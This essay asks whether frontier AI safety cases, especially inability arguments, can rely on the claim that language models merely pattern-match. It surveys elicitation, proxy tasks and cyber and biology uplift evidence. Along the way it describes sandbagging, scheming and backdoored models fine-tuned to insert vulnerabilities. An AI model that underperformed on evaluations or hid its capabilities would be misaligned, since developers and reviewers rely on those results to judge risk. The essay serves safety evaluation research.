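# Can safety cases rest on claims that a model merely pattern-matches?

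## What an inability safety case is and where a pattern-matching claim would enter it

A safety case sets out, step by step, the reasoning and evidence for believing that people can use a system in a particular way without unacceptable risk. The nuclear, aviation, rail and petrochemical industries write them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, a company usually showed that its plant was safe by following design rules, and critics objected that this gave people little reason to think through the safety of the whole plant. A safety case makes the developer responsible for that thinking, and the system is presumed unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe.

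Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have started to adopt safety cases, which Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, notes now feature in the safety policies of leading developers. Most of these systems are language models. To train one, a developer has a network of adjustable numbers predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over a vast body of text and corrects the numbers after each error. The developer then trains the network further on examples and human ratings until it follows instructions. People disagree about whether anything the resulting models do counts as reasoning. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, sets out the sceptical view that language models are "statistical pattern matchers". On this view, they turn a context into probabilities for the next token, and output that looks like reasoning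 reflects statistical regularities.

If the sceptics are right that a language model merely pattern-matches, a developer might argue in a safety case that the model is too weak to do serious harm. Whether that argument would succeed depends on what the safety case has to establish.

### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Their sketch of a case for an imaginary model gives an idea of how definite these have to be. The objective is that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The scope is a model open to anyone with a free online account, and it comes with an expiry condition. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software and for some further training, and once the model has outrun that allowance the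 developer must write a new case. (Buhl and colleagues offer all this as an illustration and don't vouch for its soundness.)

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument of a safety case in a notation of claims, arguments and evidence. Claims are statements about the world, which are vague at the top of the case ("the AI system cannot uplift cyberattackers") and specific enough at the bottom for a test result or an audit report to settle them. Arguments are the steps from one claim to another. In a decomposition, the developer breaks a claim into parts, such as dividing total cyber risk into kinds of attack. In a substitution, the developer replaces a claim that nobody can check directly with one that somebody can, so "the model is poor at finding software vulnerabilities" becomes "the model fails this set of vulnerability-finding exercises".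 Each step needs a side-claim to make it valid, which in this example is that the exercises and test conditions resemble real tasks and conditions. Goemans and colleagues also record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient.

### Inability and its alternatives

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might make into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the system could not cause the harm even with no safeguards in place, like a robber who is an infant and can't walk yet. In a control argument, monitoring or isolation stops a system that could otherwise do damage, as jail stops the robber. In a trustworthiness argument, the system could cause harm but does not, like a robber who is free and able to steal but doesn't. In a deference argument,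 the developer relies on a credible AI adviser that vouches for other systems, as the diamond's owner might hire a security service and take its manager's word that the diamond is safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four in that order as models get stronger.

Inability is the simplest argument for safety, and the one developers have relied on most. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* calls it the implicit argument behind any use of capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. It is also demanding, because safeguards don't count towards it. The developer has to assume that anyone can download the model and that every restriction has been removed.

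Clymer and colleagues' standard version needs some vocabulary. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the best performance a model is capable of. One cheap method is chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a division of the task into steps. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples or tasks. A proxy task is a test task that evaluators choose so that failing it is evidence of being unable to do the real harmful task. With those terms in hand, the argument has six premises:

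1. A red team (people who play the attacker) has identified strategies by which users or the system itself could cause the harm if nothing restrained them.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them is also unable to carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at those tasks.
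5. The system will stay unable for as long as the deployment lasts, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the users and with the system.

Proxy tasks exist because testing directly whether a model can help make a bioweapon would be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest using a set of questions on bioweapon development instead, with 50% accuracy as the threshold. For a system that might earn money and copy itself across the internet, they suggest checking whether it can, without help, set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

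One success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may only show that the tester asked badly. The red team therefore does the proxy tasks itself, trains the model on those demonstrations, and tests it again. Clymer and colleagues call this supervised fine-tuning the "gold standard" for inability arguments. They put less weight on a failure after reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that happens to earn a reward but does little to make a model explore. Supervised fine-tuning can still miss an ability. The model might be able to do the task in a way that the demonstrations never show, the data might be too scarce or too uniform, the optimisation might go wrong, or a sufficiently advanced system might resist the training. Clymer and colleagues concede that the assumptions behind the method "are currently not well understood".

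Scaffolds make the premises about the future and about the red team harder to support, since no red team will find the best scaffold for every task. The developer can respond with a margin of safety, showing that the model fails much easier versions of the dangerous task, so that a better scaffold would still leave it well short. This margin shrinks as models improve, so UK AISI wants confidence in an inability argument to fall as scores approach the threshold. Near the threshold, it begins to matter whether the tests are realistic, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is deliberately underperforming. Clymer and colleagues rate inability testing strong on practicality and maximum strength but weak on scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

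All six premises are about what happens when competent people try hard to get the model to do the task, not how the model arrives at its answers.

### A worked example: cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues apply the scheme to one kind of harm, with the objective that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They do not set a numerical threshold for "unacceptable" because, they argue, nobody can yet evaluate one reliably.

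Goemans and colleagues then split attacks into conventional and novel. Conventional attacks resemble known ones, so a developer can list them and test for them. Novel attacks don't, and they may be impossible to foresee or test for, so the template includes no capability tests for them. Instead, the developer shows that it will monitor the model's use and the wider threat landscape, rewrite the safety case if it finds new risks, and take the model offline in an emergency. They give two defeaters for this argument. Harm could occur faster than anyone can respond, particularly where people run downloaded copies of the model, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

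On the conventional side the next step is a list of risk models, each of which joins an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example the attacker is a technical non-expert, the method is finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the target is critical national infrastructure. The claim to establish is that the model can't raise this person to the level of the next attacker up the scale, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Developers should begin with the easiest risk models, because a system that can't enable a basic attack is unlikely to enable a sophisticated one. (This takes for granted that what is hard for people is hard for models in roughly the same order, which seems a substantial assumption.)

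The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set covers discovery, such as finding which file contains a vulnerability and then which lines of code, and another covers exploitation. The pass mark is based on human scores, so evaluators need to know, ideally from an experiment, how a non-expert and an apprentice would score with only an internet search to help them.

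The next step is the evaluation, in which the model can work alone, work with an evaluator who oversees it and gives hints, or be used by volunteers whose results the evaluators compare with those of people working without it. In every set-up, the low score has to reflect the model's real limit. Goemans and colleagues say it might not if the evaluators made too little effort or if the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker in the risk model. Modest elicitation may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker. For a state, the evaluators should keep refining prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning until the gains tail off. Even then, a state might hold private data on vulnerabilities that would make its own fine-tuning work better.

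That is a lot of work to support one claim about one attacker, and it doesn't cover novel attacks, so a shortcut would be useful.

### Arguing from how a system works

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn et al., 2024) describes capability testing more generally, in four steps. Evaluators draw a graph of the capabilities that lead to the harm and how they depend on one another, write tasks that measure those capabilities, run the tasks to estimate probabilities of success, and combine these into one probability for the dangerous capability. In practice, people rarely make all four steps explicit. The result can be trusted only to the extent that four assumptions hold: the graph includes every relevant capability, the tasks cover the whole graph, the tasks are realistic enough to predict behaviour in deployment, and elicitation has brought out close to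 the model's best performance.

In a footnote, they allow that an inability argument could in principle come instead from understanding the system, without any tests. Their "trivial example" is GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Anyone who knows its architecture and training data can conclude that it cannot process audio.

This argument is so convincing because its premise can be checked and its conclusion follows almost by definition. GPT-2 accepts only text tokens as input. An engineer can confirm this by reading the code, and no prompt can change it. Since GPT-2 has no way to receive sound, it cannot process sound.

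Even so, the conclusion holds only for GPT-2 by itself. GPT-2 combined with a speech-to-text program can respond to a recording. Balesni and colleagues similarly warn that an argument from what a system lacks gets harder to make as systems become more autonomous, because a highly autonomous system could acquire what it lacks without its deployer intending it.

Like "GPT-2 has no audio input", "the model merely pattern-matches" describes the inside of a system and is meant to show that the system can't do something. But engineers can't confirm the pattern-matching claim by reading the code, and no inability follows from it by definition. Højer concludes that reasoning-like output comes with no guarantee of logical consistency. An inability argument needs a guarantee that the model will fail at the harmful task, and a model that isn't guaranteed to be right may still often be right.

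Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, ask decision-makers to identify the idealisations and simplifications in a safety case, which they call "felicitous falsehoods" after the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and to show that each is true enough for the decision in hand. The pattern-matching claim looks like such a simplification. It might be true enough for deciding whether to rely on a model's proofs without checking them, but not for deciding whether to publish its weights.

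### Where the pattern-matching claim could go

A developer could use the claim that a model merely pattern-matches in place of tests. The developer would argue that the model succeeds by matching inputs to patterns it learned in training and does not reason, that a system which only pattern-matches cannot do the harmful task, and that the model therefore cannot do it. People who argue this way tend to leave the second step, the linking premise, unstated. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a category that fits this argument, the "intrinsic argument", in which internal model behaviours inherently limit risk. It gives refusal and "bounded reasoning" as examples. Its worked example is about training a model to refuse, so it leaves open what a case based on bounded reasoning would look like.

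The pattern-matching argument is attractive because the developer needs no red team, proxy tasks or fine-tuning. It would even seem to cover novel attacks, where Goemans and colleagues had nothing to test, because a system that can only recombine what it has seen surely can't invent a new kind of attack. But the linking premise now has to replace all six of Clymer and colleagues' premises.

Balesni and colleagues met a close relative of the linking premise in their own subject, scheming, which is their word for an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They write the risk as a product:

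P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(AI can scheme) × P(AI will scheme | AI can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | AI will scheme)

If a developer shows that a model lacks the reasoning needed to scheme, the first factor drops towards zero, and so does the product. But some of the same outcomes can occur without scheming. For example, someone could fine-tune a model to insert vulnerabilities into code under certain conditions, as researchers have done experimentally, even if the model could never have devised the plan itself. Balesni and colleagues therefore add an explicit assumption that a model incapable of scheming reasoning will not cause those outcomes in some other way. They ask for separate evidence to support it, such as evidence that nobody has poisoned the training data or that the model would be too weak to do harm even after such fine-tuning. A safety case based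 on the claim that a model doesn't reason would need the same assumption and supporting evidence.

Alternatively, a developer could run the tests and then cite the claim as a reason to trust a failing result. If a model scored below the apprentice on the capture-the-flag exercises and a reviewer suspected poor elicitation, the developer could reply that a pattern-matcher would be expected to fail and that no prompt or scaffold will change this. If the claim were well supported, it would back up the premise that the model stays unable through deployment. It would also help with gaps in the set of tasks. Balesni and colleagues accept an incomplete set where failure on the existing tests strongly predicts failure on the missing ones, and a general account of why a model fails could justify that prediction.

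This use of the claim is more modest and easier to defend, but it can easily become circular. If the evidence that a model only pattern-matches is a set of failed tests, the reviewer's worry about elicitation applies to those tests too. Sandbagging raises a similar problem. One way to rule it out is to argue that the model can't reason well enough to underperform on purpose, but Balesni and colleagues point out that this argument is unavailable when the test measures the capabilities that sandbagging requires. If a developer used it to defend a failed reasoning test, they would be assuming the inability that the test is supposed to show.

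### Whether any published safety case makes the argument

No published safety case appears to rest explicitly on the claim that a model merely pattern-matches. The best-known inability case, which Google DeepMind wrote for Gemini 2.5 Pro, relies on threat modelling and proxy-task results, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

Almost the whole argument appears outside the safety-case literature, in the University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), a press release about research with the Technical University of Darmstadt. After thousands of experiments, the researchers attributed language models' apparently new abilities to a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and skill with language, and they found no emergent complex reasoning. The university concluded that the models "remain inherently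 controllable, predictable and safe", but the release does not include the premise needed to connect the finding to that conclusion. The university also acknowledged that people can still misuse the technology, which is the risk the cyber template addresses. The models studied are now several generations old.

Among developers, Anthropic has come closest, in the system cards for its Claude models. One threshold it assesses there is whether a model could substitute for the scarce specialists a team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview did not cross this threshold because of "limitations in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment, and hypothesis triage". In June it reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5, but called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September it judged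 that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold either, citing "weak novel ideation, poor strategic judgment" and errors that only an expert would catch. It is probably no coincidence that Anthropic uses this language about novel weapons, which are the counterpart of the novel attacks that Goemans and colleagues had no tests for.

These phrases summarise how particular models performed when particular people used them, though out of context they could be mistaken for the pattern-matching claim. Biology experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for the help it provided, and no expert has yet given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Participants also found that it kept converging on the same design however they prompted it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with the verdict but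 objects that it depends too heavily on a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, with only three for chemical weapons. Model weaknesses like these are a matter of degree and can shrink from one model to the next. Anthropic did not rely on them alone, and applied to Mythos 5.1 the expanded restrictions on dual-use biology research that it had chosen for Mythos 5.

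## Stating what "merely pattern-matches" means

The claim that a language model merely pattern-matches can mean at least five things. Four of these predict that the model will fail at certain tasks, so they could support an inability argument if the predictions were correct. The fifth is a philosophical claim whose truth doesn't depend on what the model can do. A safety case reviewer has to find out which one the developer means, because evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

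### Five meanings

The narrowest meaning is recall, where the model answers by reproducing text it memorised in training. Such a model would do well on problems whose solutions are in its training data and fail on problems written afterwards. This does not describe the best current models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts how an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem in May 2026. The problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, was a famous open question, so the model had no written solution to recall. Recall may still explain particular successes, so evaluators who want to rule it out write new problems.

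A model might instead respond to shallow cues, surface features that happen to correlate with the right answer. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching the questioners, who unknowingly tensed and relaxed as the taps approached the right number. When the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans failed. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, uses the horse as a cautionary tale in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). A perturbation test changes a problem's wording but keeps its logic, so a model that depends on shallow cues will score worse on it.

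Another meaning of the claim is that models lack general procedures such as long multiplication, which works for numbers of any length. On this reading, models solve short cases by piecing together familiar fragments, and fail as the cases get longer. Researchers at Apple reported failures of this kind in 2025 on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The prediction is testable, but testers have to rule out occasional mistakes as the cause, because even a person who knows the procedure will slip somewhere in a thousand steps.

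The claim can also mean that a model fails outside its training distribution, the range of inputs that its training examples represent. That range is hard to define for ordinary language, but *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) gives a workable definition of pattern matching. Two pieces of input are functionally equivalent if they produced identical outputs in every context where both appeared in training. A learner pattern-matches when it treats equivalent pieces as interchangeable in a context where only one of them appeared in training.

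Suppose the training data give the same mayor and river for Ann's home town and Ben's, and also give Ann's postcode but not Ben's. A pattern-matcher can swap Ann for Ben and produce the same postcode for him. If the data contain nothing about Carla that they also contain about Ann or Ben, the pattern-matcher has no basis for an answer about her. The coverage of the training data is the set of inputs that a learner can reach by swaps of this kind, and pattern matching is defined as generalisation within that coverage.

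So even a pure pattern-matcher can correctly answer questions that its training data doesn't answer. It should fail outside the coverage, but finding where that is requires knowing the training data, and even the developer would struggle to do this for a model trained on a large part of the internet. The paper's experiments also deliberately exclude other ways of generalising, two of which the paper describes, so they can't show that a large language model has no other way to generalise.

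The last meaning is that the model doesn't understand anything. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers written Chinese questions by following a rulebook. His answers are so good that people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle concluded that the man still doesn't understand Chinese. Philosophers still argue about this, but the answers are by stipulation as good as a native speaker's. If the questions were about making a nerve agent, the answers would be just as useful. A lack of understanding doesn't imply that the model will fail at anything, so a developer can't offer it as evidence of inability.

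A developer also can't settle which meaning applies by pointing to how the model was built. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny network, of the same general type as a language model, to add numbers modulo 113 (the total goes back to 0 when it reaches 113). The network soon got its training examples right but did badly on other sums, as you would expect if it were recalling answers. After much more training on the same examples, it got the other sums right too, and when the researchers examined its internal workings, they found a general method based on trigonometry. The network's architecture and training objective stayed the same throughout.

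### The sceptics and their critics in 2026

When Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of language models, says that they merely pattern-match, he mostly means that they lack general procedures. His *LLMs don't do formal reasoning* repeats an argument from his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that reliable reasoning needs variables and operations over them, as in algebra. The rule that x + y equals y + x holds for numbers that nobody has ever added, so a system that has the rule doesn't need an example of each sum. Belle and Marcus argue that making models larger won't give them such procedures, and recommend neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with a system that manipulates symbols. Marcus still saw "persistent weaknesses around planning, reasoning and generalization" when he wrote *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* in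 April 2026.

After OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared in September, Marcus (2026) accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that it builds and manipulates symbolic models of its surroundings, and took this as vindication. He called the robustness of that ability the key question, and wrote that he felt less confident about what the system can and can't do without a clearer sense of how it works. A developer could therefore hardly cite him in an inability case for Astra.

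François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, is more concerned with novelty. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3 in March, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People could solve all of them, and frontier systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

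This was a good claim by the standards of the debate because it named the tasks and made clear what would count against it, but results contradicted it about six months later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the second set-up by December.

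The early scores were also weaker evidence of inability than they looked. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* explains that the scoring squares a system's efficiency relative to people, so a system that needs 100 steps where a person needs 10 gets 1%. A model could finish every level slowly and still score below 1%. This scoring is reasonable for Chollet's purpose of measuring how efficiently a system learns, but an attacker might not mind the extra steps.

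Mitchell worries that models may be right for the wrong reasons. In one of her studies, described in Quanta Magazine, reasoning models (language models trained to write out long chains of thought) did well on visual puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks these models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which is somewhere between pattern-matching and reasoning but closer to pattern-matching. His group replaced a model's correct written steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones and found that it did no worse on a formal reasoning task. But Mitchell and Kambhampati both accept that the models work. Mitchell compares them to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which is useful even though it relies on statistical associations that nobody can spell out. Their view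 is about how models succeed and shouldn't be read as a list of things models can't do.

Some sceptics distrust tests more generally, because benchmark questions leak into training data and developers tune their models to do well on them, so a high score may not carry over to real work. This is a good reason to doubt that a model is competent enough to rely on, but it doesn't support an inability case, which needs a reason to believe a low score.

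Others object to the word "merely". Parts of a language model certainly respond to patterns in the input, but "merely" adds that the model memorises, can't generalise and can't plan, and each of those claims needs its own evidence. They also reject the assumption that a system either reasons or doesn't. Anyone with limited time, including a human expert, relies on rules of thumb, so it is more useful to ask how widely those rules work. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a neural network with a single layer cannot compute "one or the other but not both". The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover the networks with more layers that engineers went on to build.

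Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI makes a similar point about Apple's results, which he blames on a training quirk in now-obsolete models. He told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Bubeck has an obvious interest in saying so, but every researcher the magazine interviewed acknowledged that negative findings, especially from smaller open models, may not apply to the latest products. By mid-2026 nobody in the debate denied that models produce significant and correct results, and the argument was about how they do so.

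### Competence and performance

Psychologists have long distinguished competence, what a system's internal representations equip it to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons of people and machines in 2020. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, give an example of the gap. People who can state the rule for telling odd numbers from even ones are slow to judge that 798 is even, and often call it odd. Many who get it right still say that 798 is "less even" than 400. Their answers depend on irrelevant digits even though they know the rule.

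A tester can therefore overestimate or underestimate competence. Hans seemed able to do arithmetic when he couldn't, while an error about 798 can make a competent person seem incompetent. Underestimating competence is the dangerous mistake in an inability case, and evaluators use elicitation to guard against it. With an open model, researchers can also examine the representations directly.

### An experiment on people and models

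The psychologists Studdiford and Lupyan tested whether people make the kind of errors that sceptics take as proof that a model isn't reasoning. They used 433 short problems about everyday events, each with two possible answers. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the solver has to say whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. Another version replaces Chicago with a painting. Ali's turn doesn't move either the city or the painting, so someone reasoning from a general model of directions should find both versions equally easy.

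The 142 people, recruited online, averaged 0.71, where guessing would give 0.5. Of the 46 models, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.87, while Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model, did about as well as the people. (The paper is inconsistent about some of its numbers. Its methods section mentions 25 models, but its list has 46.)

People and models tended to make the same mistakes. Both did worse on compass directions for nearby objects, such as a painting, than for distant cities. Both knew that soup on the stove gets warmer when Ali turns on the stove, but both also tended to say this of soup on the table. In a follow-up that changed only the food, 79% of people recognised that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% recognised this for stew. Across the 22 combinations of category and question format, the answers of Gemma 4 12B, the model that resembled people most,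 correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. Carelessness doesn't explain the human mistakes, because when the researchers showed a second group of people the questions they had failed, they tended to fail them again, and some wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

So far this is only a similarity in performance. To find out what produced it, Studdiford and Lupyan intervened on the models' attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the text. (The paper also calls them neurons, which usually means something smaller.) For each problem, they wrote three variants that changed the relation and therefore the answer, such as north to south, and three that changed only the content, such as painting to mountain. They then ran a model on the original problem, replaced one head's activity with its activity on a variant, and measured how much the model's preference for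 the right answer shifted. A head counts as abstraction-sensitive if changing the relation shifts the preference more than changing the content, and as content-sensitive if the reverse is true.

They then switched heads off, beginning with the most specialised. Gemma 4 12B quickly stopped resembling people as it lost its content-sensitive heads. Switching off the abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The result held across the 15 models they examined this way. Losing the content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more, though the statistical evidence for that is weaker.

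If that is right, the parts of the model that respond to seemingly irrelevant details also help it get answers right. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that this is because details usually matter in everyday life, so a system that abstracted away from them would often do worse. A system can then both pattern-match and be competent, as people are. The participants who were wrong about the stew can presumably still cook dinner, and we wouldn't conclude from their answers that they were unable to plan a burglary.

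The experiment supports only limited conclusions. The best performers, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people made. The researchers could not inspect these models' internals, so their suggestion that such models have learned to form abstractions suited to the task, without having more abstract representations overall, is a guess. They also don't claim that models lack abstract models of the world, since they found heads that track abstract structure. The content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage affects all later processing, and the randomly chosen comparison heads don't appear to be matched by layer, so the results may somewhat exaggerate the contrast. The experiment also didn't examine the mechanisms behind people's errors, which could have other causes. Two-way choices about soup and paintings are weak evidence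 about the long expert tasks that a safety case covers. The experiment undermines the inference that a model can't do a task because it pattern-matches, but it doesn't show that any particular model can do the task.

### Rewriting the claim so that a test could refute it

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and then believed the names. His remedy, quoted in Quanta Magazine, was to rename the part G0034 and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. This works just as well on unflattering names. Suppose a developer writes, "The model merely pattern-matches, so it cannot help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure." Replacing the label gives "The model has property G0034, so it cannot help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure", which a reviewer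 has no way to check.

The cyber template from Goemans and colleagues already supplies a task, which is finding vulnerabilities in capture-the-flag exercises. The developer still has to choose a meaning. Say it is failure outside the training distribution, so that the model finds flaws resembling published ones and misses the others. With invented numbers, the claim might become:

> With a debugger, a code-search tool and ten attempts per program, the model will find the flaw in at most 2 of 40 programs whose flaws resemble nothing published before its training ended. It will find the flaw in at least 30 of 40 programs of similar length and difficulty whose flaws do resemble published ones. If it finds 3 or more of the unfamiliar flaws, the claim is false.

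The test includes familiar exercises because a weak model would fail both these and the unfamiliar ones. Its inability might be real, but pattern-matching would not explain it, and the developer could not use pattern-matching to predict how the model would do on tasks outside the test.

Independent experts should sort the flaws into familiar and unfamiliar before anyone runs the model. Otherwise the developer can respond to every success by saying the flaw must have resembled something in the training data, and no result could refute the claim. The score should count any flaw the model finds, however slowly, for the reason discussed with ARC-AGI-3. The number of exercises also matters, because a score of 2 out of 40 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of about 17%, which may be far too high for the harm in question.

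The rewritten claim also makes it easier to see that a developer who says the model only matches patterns is admitting that it succeeds where the patterns are familiar. This matters because many real attacks exploit familiar kinds of flaw.

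## Checking whether a pattern-matcher could still cause harm

Once a developer has said what "merely pattern-matches" means, a reviewer can write out the whole argument:

1. The model only pattern-matches.
2. Whatever only pattern-matches cannot do the harmful task.
3. Therefore, the model cannot do the harmful task.

The conclusion follows from the two premises only if "pattern-matches" means the same thing in both, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both believable.

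In a weak sense, a model pattern-matches if it finds its answers by swapping and recombining pieces of its training data. The first premise may be true of at least some models in this sense, but the second, linking premise is then doubtful, because people can do a lot of harm by recombining familiar pieces. In a strong sense, a pattern-matcher can only return what it has seen or something very close to it. Such a system probably couldn't carry out an unfamiliar attack, so the linking premise becomes plausible, but nobody has shown that current models are this limited.

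To use invented numbers, a developer might be 90% sure of the first premise in the weak sense and, given that, 20% sure of the linking premise. The argument then supports its conclusion to 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. In the strong sense, the two figures might be 20% and 90%, which also gives 18%. The model may still be unable to do the task for some other reason. A developer who uses the weak sense for the first premise and the strong sense for the linking premise can multiply the two 90% figures and wrongly arrive at 81%.

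Showing that a model merely pattern-matches would not rule out harm, because a model that can't do a whole task might still help someone who can do the rest. Software can also do damage without reasoning. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers.

### Recombining known methods

A pattern-matcher can harm a program's owners without inventing anything. If someone has published an attack on one program and a second program has the same kind of flaw, a pattern-matcher that treats the two as interchangeable can adapt the attack to the second, even though nobody has attacked that program before.

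The cyber template from Goemans and colleagues mostly covers this kind of attack. They noted in 2024 that no language model release had yet led to a novel cyberattack.

In a similar case from biology, Samuel King and colleagues used a language model trained on genetic sequences to generate viable bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The pseudonymous blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, argues that these were not really novel. The post compares the work to training a model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then asking for a long poem that starts with that poem's first line. If that is right, the genetic model pattern-matched in something close to the strong sense. Eukaryote still wants researchers to stop, which is consistent with this argument because a virus that closely resembles a known one can still infect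 its host. Proving that a model only makes near-copies of known viruses would therefore not show that the model is harmless.

### Trying many times

A model that usually fails can still succeed if somebody runs it often enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 500. The average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate, so at two dollars an attempt it would be 200 dollars, which an attacker might consider cheap. An evaluator who ran the model ten times would probably have seen it fail every time.

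In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) expect sophisticated attackers to ignore a model that is no better than their own staff, unless it saves them enough money or automates enough of the work. A system that performs below human level could therefore still make new attacks possible. Barnett and Thiergart also cite a test in which allowing a model several attempts at each problem raised its success rate from 71% to 100%.

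The formula applies only under certain conditions, and a defender of the linking premise can appeal to them. The attempts must be independent, so repetition gains little if the model fails for the same reason every time. The attacker must also be able to recognise a success and must lose little from each failure. These conditions all hold for someone sending fraudulent messages to thousands of people, since the victims who reply identify the successes. They don't all hold for someone whose every attempt takes a month in a laboratory, or whose first failure alerts the police.

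### Helping a person who supplies the reasoning

A model can also contribute to harm by giving facts, instructions or corrections to a person who does the planning. Researchers call the resulting improvement in what that person can do "uplift".

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on benchmark questions about troubleshooting in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This gave reason to worry, but it was unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

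The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and an inventory that included materials they didn't need. All of them could use the internet, and one of the two groups, with 77 people, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

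The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). None of the individual tasks showed a significant difference either. Cell culture came closest, with 68.8% of the model group succeeding compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059).

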